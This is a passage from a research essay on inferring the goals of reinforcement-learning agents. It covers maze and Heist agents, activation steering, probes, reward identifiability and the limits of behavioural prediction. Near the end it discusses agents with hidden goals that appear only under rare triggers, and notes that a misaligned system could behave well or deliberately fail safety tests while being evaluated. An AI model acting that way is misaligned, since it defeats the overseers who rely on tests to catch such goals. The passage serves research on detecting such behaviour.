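*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) describes another maze agent that kept moving towards the top-right corner, even when nothing marked the corner as a goal.

### Four objects and a fixed order

A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied competing goals in an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. Each level contains a gem and up to three keys, which open locks of the same colour. The agent must collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, before it can reach the gem. The student used a smaller version of the maze agent's network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. The agent mastered the game after training for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

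The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of runs it collected the blue key first, following the order it had learned.

This makes "blue first" a very strong baseline. Someone who knew only the rules of the game and guessed that the agent would follow the usual order would correctly predict 93% of these first choices. Goal features could improve on that by at most seven percentage points, and only in runs where the agent breaks the order.

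To see how the network represents its targets, the student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor, kept the agent's route fixed, and recorded the average activation of each channel. In the later layers, the same channels were active for every object, at different levels, rather than each object having its own channel. As the agent moved along the corridor, the levels for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer (conv3a) and 0.931 in the next (conv4a).

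If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount might change which object the agent goes for. The student tried a range of such offsets in the cross-shaped maze, and these were among the results:

| Layer | Offset | Object collected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
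| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best for the gem | Gem | 50% |

Changing a single number made the agent go to the green key instead of the blue one in almost all runs, and the agent could still navigate. Vectors made from the difference between objects, like the cheese vector, had worked much less well.

The student found a possible reason in how the activations change during an episode. In many channels, the values are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object jump to near zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive offset would therefore make the activations at the start of an episode look like those from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

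This explains the first switch but not the rest of the table. On this account, increasing the positive offset in conv4a should change the target to the red key and then to the gem. But the red key needed a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a, and the gem was hardly reachable from conv4a (3%). The student suggests a kind of wraparound and concedes that it is hard to predict which value will produce which target. The 94% is also the best result from a sweep over many values, so it shows that some offset works but is weaker evidence about what the network's usual activation levels mean.

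### Removing the competition

In a second intervention, the student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which removed the negative values that seem to mark an arm as worth visiting. The agent went to the fourth arm in every run, although the walls were unchanged and it could have walked anywhere. This is stronger evidence than the first intervention provided, because zero lies within the normal range of these activations and the result therefore doesn't depend on extreme values.

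The student then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which objects they held, and 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect every time. Removing one channel from that set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The channels therefore seem to mark places to visit more than the objects in them.

A success rate of 100% is impressive control, but it does not solve the selection problem. Ruling out three arms left only one candidate, so the result does not explain why the agent normally chooses the blue key over the green one when both are marked. Zeroing only the blue key's arm would be more informative, because an agent that had learned the order should then go for the green key, whichever arm that key was in.

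The student also trained linear probes to read the current target and the direction of the next move from each layer:

| What the probe reads | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction of next move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The last three layers are fully connected, so every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. The student interprets the results as two phases, in which the network first identifies its target and then determines how to reach it. The direction scores are lower and don't rise steadily, so the phases are not clearly separated.

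The high scores for the target may also overstate how well the probe detects what the agent is pursuing. In an ordinary level, the remaining keys determine the next target, so a probe could score almost 100% just by detecting whether the blue key is still in the maze. The runs in the cross-shaped maze where the agent skipped the blue key would test for this. If the probe's output was "blue" while the agent was walking to the green key, the probe would be tracking the usual order of the keys rather than the agent's choice.

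Finally, the student set single channels to chosen values at one place in the maze. Different values in the same channel attracted the agent to different objects. But most of the successful values lay well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the network would almost never produce them by itself. The same happened with features from sparse autoencoders, which the student trained to check whether the channels were just mixtures of separate features for each object. As far as the autoencoders could show, they weren't. Most of these results come from one stage of one agent's training, and the details of individual channels drifted as training went on.

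### Several goals, or one goal and poor eyesight?

Turner and his colleagues interpret the maze agent through shard theory, a view of how learning produces values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. It describes a trained agent as a set of "shards", influences on its decisions that become active in particular contexts. In a comment on the blog post, Turner included among the theory's claims that agents will have several goals, that one can predict which goal a situation activates from its similarity to the situations in which the agent was rewarded, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits that one can manipulate separately. On this reading, the mouse goes for cheese near itself and near the top right because training rewarded it there.

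Alternatively, the mouse may have only one goal, reaching the cheese, but notice cheese reliably only when it is close. Otherwise it goes to the top right, where cheese has always been. This interpretation also explains why nearby cheese attracts the mouse more, and it fits the evidence that the cheese vector works by keeping the mouse from noticing the cheese.

When the researcher added cheese to the empty maze, the policy changed clearly on squares near the cheese and hardly at all far away. Linear probes could still detect whether cheese was present from almost every layer, wherever the mouse stood, with perfect accuracy in most layers and about 90% at the output. In the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough. Information about distant cheese therefore reaches the output, but the network makes little use of it. However, cheese is easy to detect in an empty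 maze, and a successful probe doesn't show that later layers pick up the information it reads.

Two other results count against the idea that the mouse passed the cheese because it perceived it too faintly. If that were the cause, strengthening the signal should help, but adding the cheese vector didn't. And if the mouse goes to the top right only to look for cheese, it should leave when it finds none. But in the maze with the dead end, the policy's most likely moves lead the mouse into the dead end and keep it there, even though the cheese is in plain view elsewhere.

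A defender of the single goal could argue that the failure happens in the later layers, which turn the picture into a decision but don't register distant cheese. That claim is hard to distinguish from the claim that distant cheese doesn't activate the cheese shard. The shard explanation has a similar weakness, because it can fit any choice the mouse makes unless it specifies beforehand when each shard takes over. The researcher who ran the empty-maze experiments noted that shard theory still lacks a precise definition of a shard in terms of a network's workings.

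Grietzer and Turner asked whether the agent's priorities stay the same as it moves through a maze, a question that could produce a sharper test. A mouse that gives fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounts both by the number of steps, should never turn back. From D in the first 7 × 7 maze, the cheese is six steps away and the corner eight. If the mouse prefers the cheese there and takes one step towards it, the distances become five and nine, so it has even more reason to continue. If the policy's most probable action at D led towards the cheese and its most probable action on the next square led back to D, that would rule out fixed values for that maze. The test would use the policy's probabilities on every square, because choices at the decision square alone can't reveal such a reversal.

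Another commenter doubted that any of this would hold for a more capable agent, because they expected better training to produce a pure cheese-finder. They offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner replied that the existing agent was not weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares sometimes did not go to it. He would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. An agent that always went for the cheese would have no selection problem, and explaining its behaviour would require only the cheese's position and a theory of how well the agent finds its way.

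## What high scores do and do not establish

Suppose researchers found an agent whose goal features scored well on every measure described above. They might then argue as follows:

1. The features predict the agent's choices in held-out situations.
2. Editing the features changes the choices as the goal account says.
3. Scrambling everything else leaves the choices as they were.
4. So the account is complete in the situations they tested.
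5. So it will also hold in new situations.

The argument fails before step 4 for the maze agent, because nobody has reported how well the eleven cheese-tracking channels alone predict its choices, or what happens when everything else is scrambled. Mini and colleagues also found that real cheese steers the agent better than any edit to those channels. But the argument would be tempting for an agent with better scores, so we should still check whether it works.

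### Five agents that always find the cheese

Imagine a mouse at a fork, with the cheese on the left or the right equally often. Channel F in its network is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. Channel G always has the same value as F, but the researchers have found only F. Here are five ways the network could use the two channels:

- **Simple:** the mouse goes to the side F marks, or picks a side at random if F is zero.
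- **Two circuits:** the network adds F and G. The mouse goes right if the sum is positive, left if it is negative, and picks a side at random if it is zero.
- **Unused feature:** the mouse goes to the side G marks. F feeds only the critic, which has no effect on actions.
- **Unnatural route:** the mouse goes to the side G marks unless F is above 3 or below −3, in which case it follows F. F never reaches such values by itself.
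- **Lamp:** the mouse follows F unless a lamp is lit, in which case it goes the other way. The lamp is dark in all the tests.

The researchers run four tests. They predict the choice from F, replace F with its value from a maze with the cheese on the other side, replace G with its value from a random maze, and set F to 5 or −5 to mark the side without cheese.

| Agent | F predicts the choice | Swapping F reverses it | Scrambling G preserves it | Strong edit to F steers the mouse |
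|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two circuits | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Unused feature | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Unnatural route | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Lamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Prediction doesn't distinguish these agents, because F tracks the cheese's location in all of them and all of them go to it. The strong edit reveals the unused feature but not the unnatural route. A swap reveals both, because it uses only values that F normally takes. Chance would give 50% in the scrambling test.

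If there are two circuits, the researchers are right that the mouse is seeking the cheese, but they have found only half of the mechanism. Swapping F and G together would reverse every choice. A middling score can therefore mean that the feature covers only part of the mechanism, even when the account names the right goal.

The simple agent shows that perfect scores support step 4. If scrambling everything except F never changes the agent's choice, the choice depends only on F in the mazes tested. This holds only if the researchers chose the feature in advance, because a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit a network.

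Scores are rarely perfect, and a separate average for each test can hide how rarely the whole account works. Suppose F predicts the choice in 85 of 100 mazes, a swap has the expected effect in 80, and scrambling preserves the choice in 80. If the failures all fall in different mazes, 15 + 20 + 20 = 55 mazes fail at least one test and 45 pass all three. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 80 pass all three. Researchers could find the actual number by running all three tests on the same mazes and reporting how many pass every one. Each score also needs a baseline and a ceiling, as in the completeness ratio.

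### One policy, many rewards

Even a complete list of the activations that a choice depends on is not enough to establish what the agent is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning approaches this problem by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

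For a worked case, take an ideal mouse that always follows the shortest path to the cheese in the first 7 × 7 maze. The run ends at the cheese or the corner. A reward on the next step counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies it by 0.9. At least three reward functions make this behaviour optimal:

- **Cheese only:** 10 for reaching the cheese.
- **Cheese and corner:** 10 for the cheese and 2 for the corner.
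- **Penalties only:** nothing for reaching the cheese, but a penalty for every step that doesn't bring the mouse closer to it.

The second reward fits because going for the cheese is worth more than the 2 the mouse could get at once, even on the square next to the corner. The cheese is 13 steps away from that square, so going for it is worth 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82.

The third comes from the first by potential shaping:

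R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a step takes the mouse from s to s′ by action a, γ is the discount factor of 0.9, and Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the run has ended. Let Φ be what a state is worth under the cheese-only reward, which is 10 × 0.9^(d−1) when the cheese is d steps away. At D, where d is 6, the possible actions then have these values, assuming that the mouse acts as well as possible afterwards:

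| Action at D | Cheese only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the cheese | 5.90 | 0 |
| Stand still | 5.31 | −0.59 |
| Up, towards the corner | 4.78 | −1.12 |

Shaping lowers the value of every action at D by 5.90, so the best action stays the same. A noisily optimal mouse would also choose each action with the same probability as before, because those probabilities depend only on the differences between values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a noisily optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other kind of change, which leaves each action's average reward in each state unchanged.

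However, a noisy mouse's mistakes would help separate "cheese only" from "cheese and corner", because it would step into the corner more often if it were rewarded for doing so. With an ideal mouse, the researchers need a different maze. If they put the mouse next to the corner and lengthen the path to the cheese, it will choose the cheese when that path is 16 steps long and the corner when it is 17. The corner must then be worth between 1.85 (10 × 0.9¹⁶) and 2.06 (10 × 0.9¹⁵).

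"Cheese only" and "penalties only" differ by potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so no maze will separate them by behaviour. They could still correspond to different features inside a network, such as a mark at the cheese for one and a map of good and bad steps for the other.

### What chosen environments can recover

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguity that experiments can and can't remove. They attach rewards to places instead of steps, which rules out rewards like "penalties only". If a researcher can observe the agent in any environment on the same set of places, only the zero point and the unit of the reward remain unknown. The exception is an agent with the same reward everywhere, which may behave in any way.

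An experimenter who can build any environment can measure how much an agent values each place in it. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places and keeps the ones it picks, as in a knockout tournament, until one best place remains. A second tournament finds the worst place. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying at some other place and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst place. The odds at which the agent switches show how much it values the other place relative to those two. Because one environment can contain many such choices, 100 places would take about 21 environments: seven for each tournament and seven to locate every value to within 1% of the range.

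Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The best of many estimates from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. With chosen mazes, the error had already fallen to 0.97 after 16 mazes.

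These results assume the agent acts optimally and has the same reward in every environment. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The maze agent doesn't clearly meet them either. It acts partly at random, and its choices may depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the path length. If they do, no fixed reward for reaching the cheese and the corner explains its choices.

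Skalse and colleagues show that an inferred reward can transfer badly to a changed environment. Suppose a mouse in a maze stays where it is when it tries to move down, because a wall is in the way. Once the wall is removed, the same action takes the mouse to a new square. If rewards may depend on where a step ends, behaviour in the old maze puts no limit on the reward for this new step. They prove that this holds for every action whose outcome has changed, even when the researcher knows the exact value of every action in the old environment. The result is less severe for simpler rewards, such as those depending only on the current place and action.

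### From tested situations to new ones

Step 5 is harder to justify than step 4, even when the agent's goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI that chooses the action its internal world model predicts will be best. They assume that an observer sees the AI's decisions, the results and the quantity it maximises, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment.

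In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients have naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree perfectly about ordinary patients but disagree about these:

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
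| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. An observer can't tell which model the AI has from any amount of data on ordinary patients. The data show how the treatments work at this blood pressure for the 40% who have it naturally, but the other 60% might respond quite differently. The observer can conclude only that the AI expects treatment 1 to change the success rate by between −40 and +80 percentage points compared with treatment 0.

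Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions for ruling out a decision. In the simplest case, let p be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and let a be how much better one decision did than the other in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can be sure the AI won't take the worse decision only if

p × a > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + a)

In the medical example, *a* is 0.5, so the fixed blood pressure would have had to occur in more than two thirds of the training cases. The *n* = 5 maze agent never encountered cheese outside the top-right region in training. By the same reasoning, its behaviour in training could not show whether it would go to such cheese or pass it, and it turned out that it sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it.

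Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. But if the observer knows only that the environment will change, and not how it will change or what effects the change will have, they can never rule out any decision.

These bounds also assume that the observer knows what the AI is maximising, which is what a goal account has to establish. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes the observer records. The range of −40 to +80 points then widens to −64 to +82. With no assumption about how the AI's notion of health relates to the observer's, the data do not narrow the possible range of −100 to +100.

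The bounds describe the worst case because they cover every internal model that fits the data, however contrived. Two choices can both fall within the bounds without being equally likely. Bellot and colleagues also show that even partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other narrows the bounds. That is a reason to look inside the agent, because evidence about its mechanisms could rule out models that are consistent with its behaviour.

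### Goals that appear only under rare conditions

The lamp agent passes every test in the table above because the lamp is never lit. More testing helps with such cases, but only to a limited degree, which can be calculated. Suppose Mini and colleagues had looked for a third goal in their 5,239 runs and found no sign of it. If the goal is visible in a share r of mazes, the probability of missing it in every run is (1 − r)^5,239. This falls to 5% when r is 0.057%, so with 95% confidence the goal is visible in at most about 0.06% of mazes, or one in 1,750.

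That is still up to 570 times in a million mazes. The team would need about three million runs without a sighting to bring the limit down to one in a million. If the lamp were lit in one maze in 10,000, it would have a 59% chance of being dark in all 5,239.

The limit also holds only for mazes drawn in the same way. A condition that never arises in the generator's mazes might arise in every maze from another source, and the agent might respond to it each time. The calculation also assumes that observers would recognise the third goal if they saw it. Some of the maze agent's runs end at neither the cheese nor the corner, so the true count of sightings may not be zero.

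A more capable agent could behave differently depending on whether it is being tested or used. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

### Can one see a goal before the agent acts on it?

Researchers might be able to find a goal in the network before it affects behaviour, since it presumably has to be there first. Some recent work supports this. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues read an agent's routes from its activations before it had moved. In a programming task, Sen Sharma and colleagues found activations in a language model that specify the next operation before the model has started on that operation.

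The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which Taufeeque and colleagues set their Sokoban agent's memory by hand. The agent turned out to prefer whichever route connects first. Ordinary play hides this preference because the shortest route normally connects first.

But in all these cases the agents were already pursuing the goals in question, and the researchers knew roughly what to look for. None of the experiments found a goal that the agent had never acted on. Predicting an agent's future moves from its internal representations can also be unreliable. In the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, it was unreliable beyond the next few moves.

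Finding a dormant goal poses two further problems. First, information about an object in a network doesn't show that the agent would pursue it. The maze network represents the cheese even when the mouse ignores it, and a network could represent a lamp just as clearly without ever responding to one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Second, according to the same survey, it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

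A dormant feature may also be inactive during testing. Researchers found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by moving the cheese and watching what changed. To find a lamp-tracking channel this way, they would have had to light a lamp, and if they had thought to do that, they could have seen its effect by watching the mouse. The network's weights, however, can be examined without lighting the lamp. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from the weights how their agent builds its routes, which suggests that one could look for unused pathways too. But they couldn't label every channel, and their network was small.

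Unnatural edits look more useful for studying what a network could do on new inputs. The hidden unit that is always zero in Makelov and colleagues' small network explains nothing the network has done so far. But if a new input could switch it on, the network would behave in a way that no earlier run had shown. Similarly, for the agent with the unnatural route in the table, the response to large values of F is irrelevant to step 4 but matters for step 5 if any possible maze could produce such values.

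One could test the reply by training some maze agents to head for a different object whenever a lamp is lit. One team would get the networks and some mazes without lamps, and another would get only the mazes and recordings of the agents' runs. Each team would have to identify which agents had a hidden goal and what triggered it. Some of the agents should have no hidden goal, because otherwise a team could get a perfect detection score by reporting one every time.
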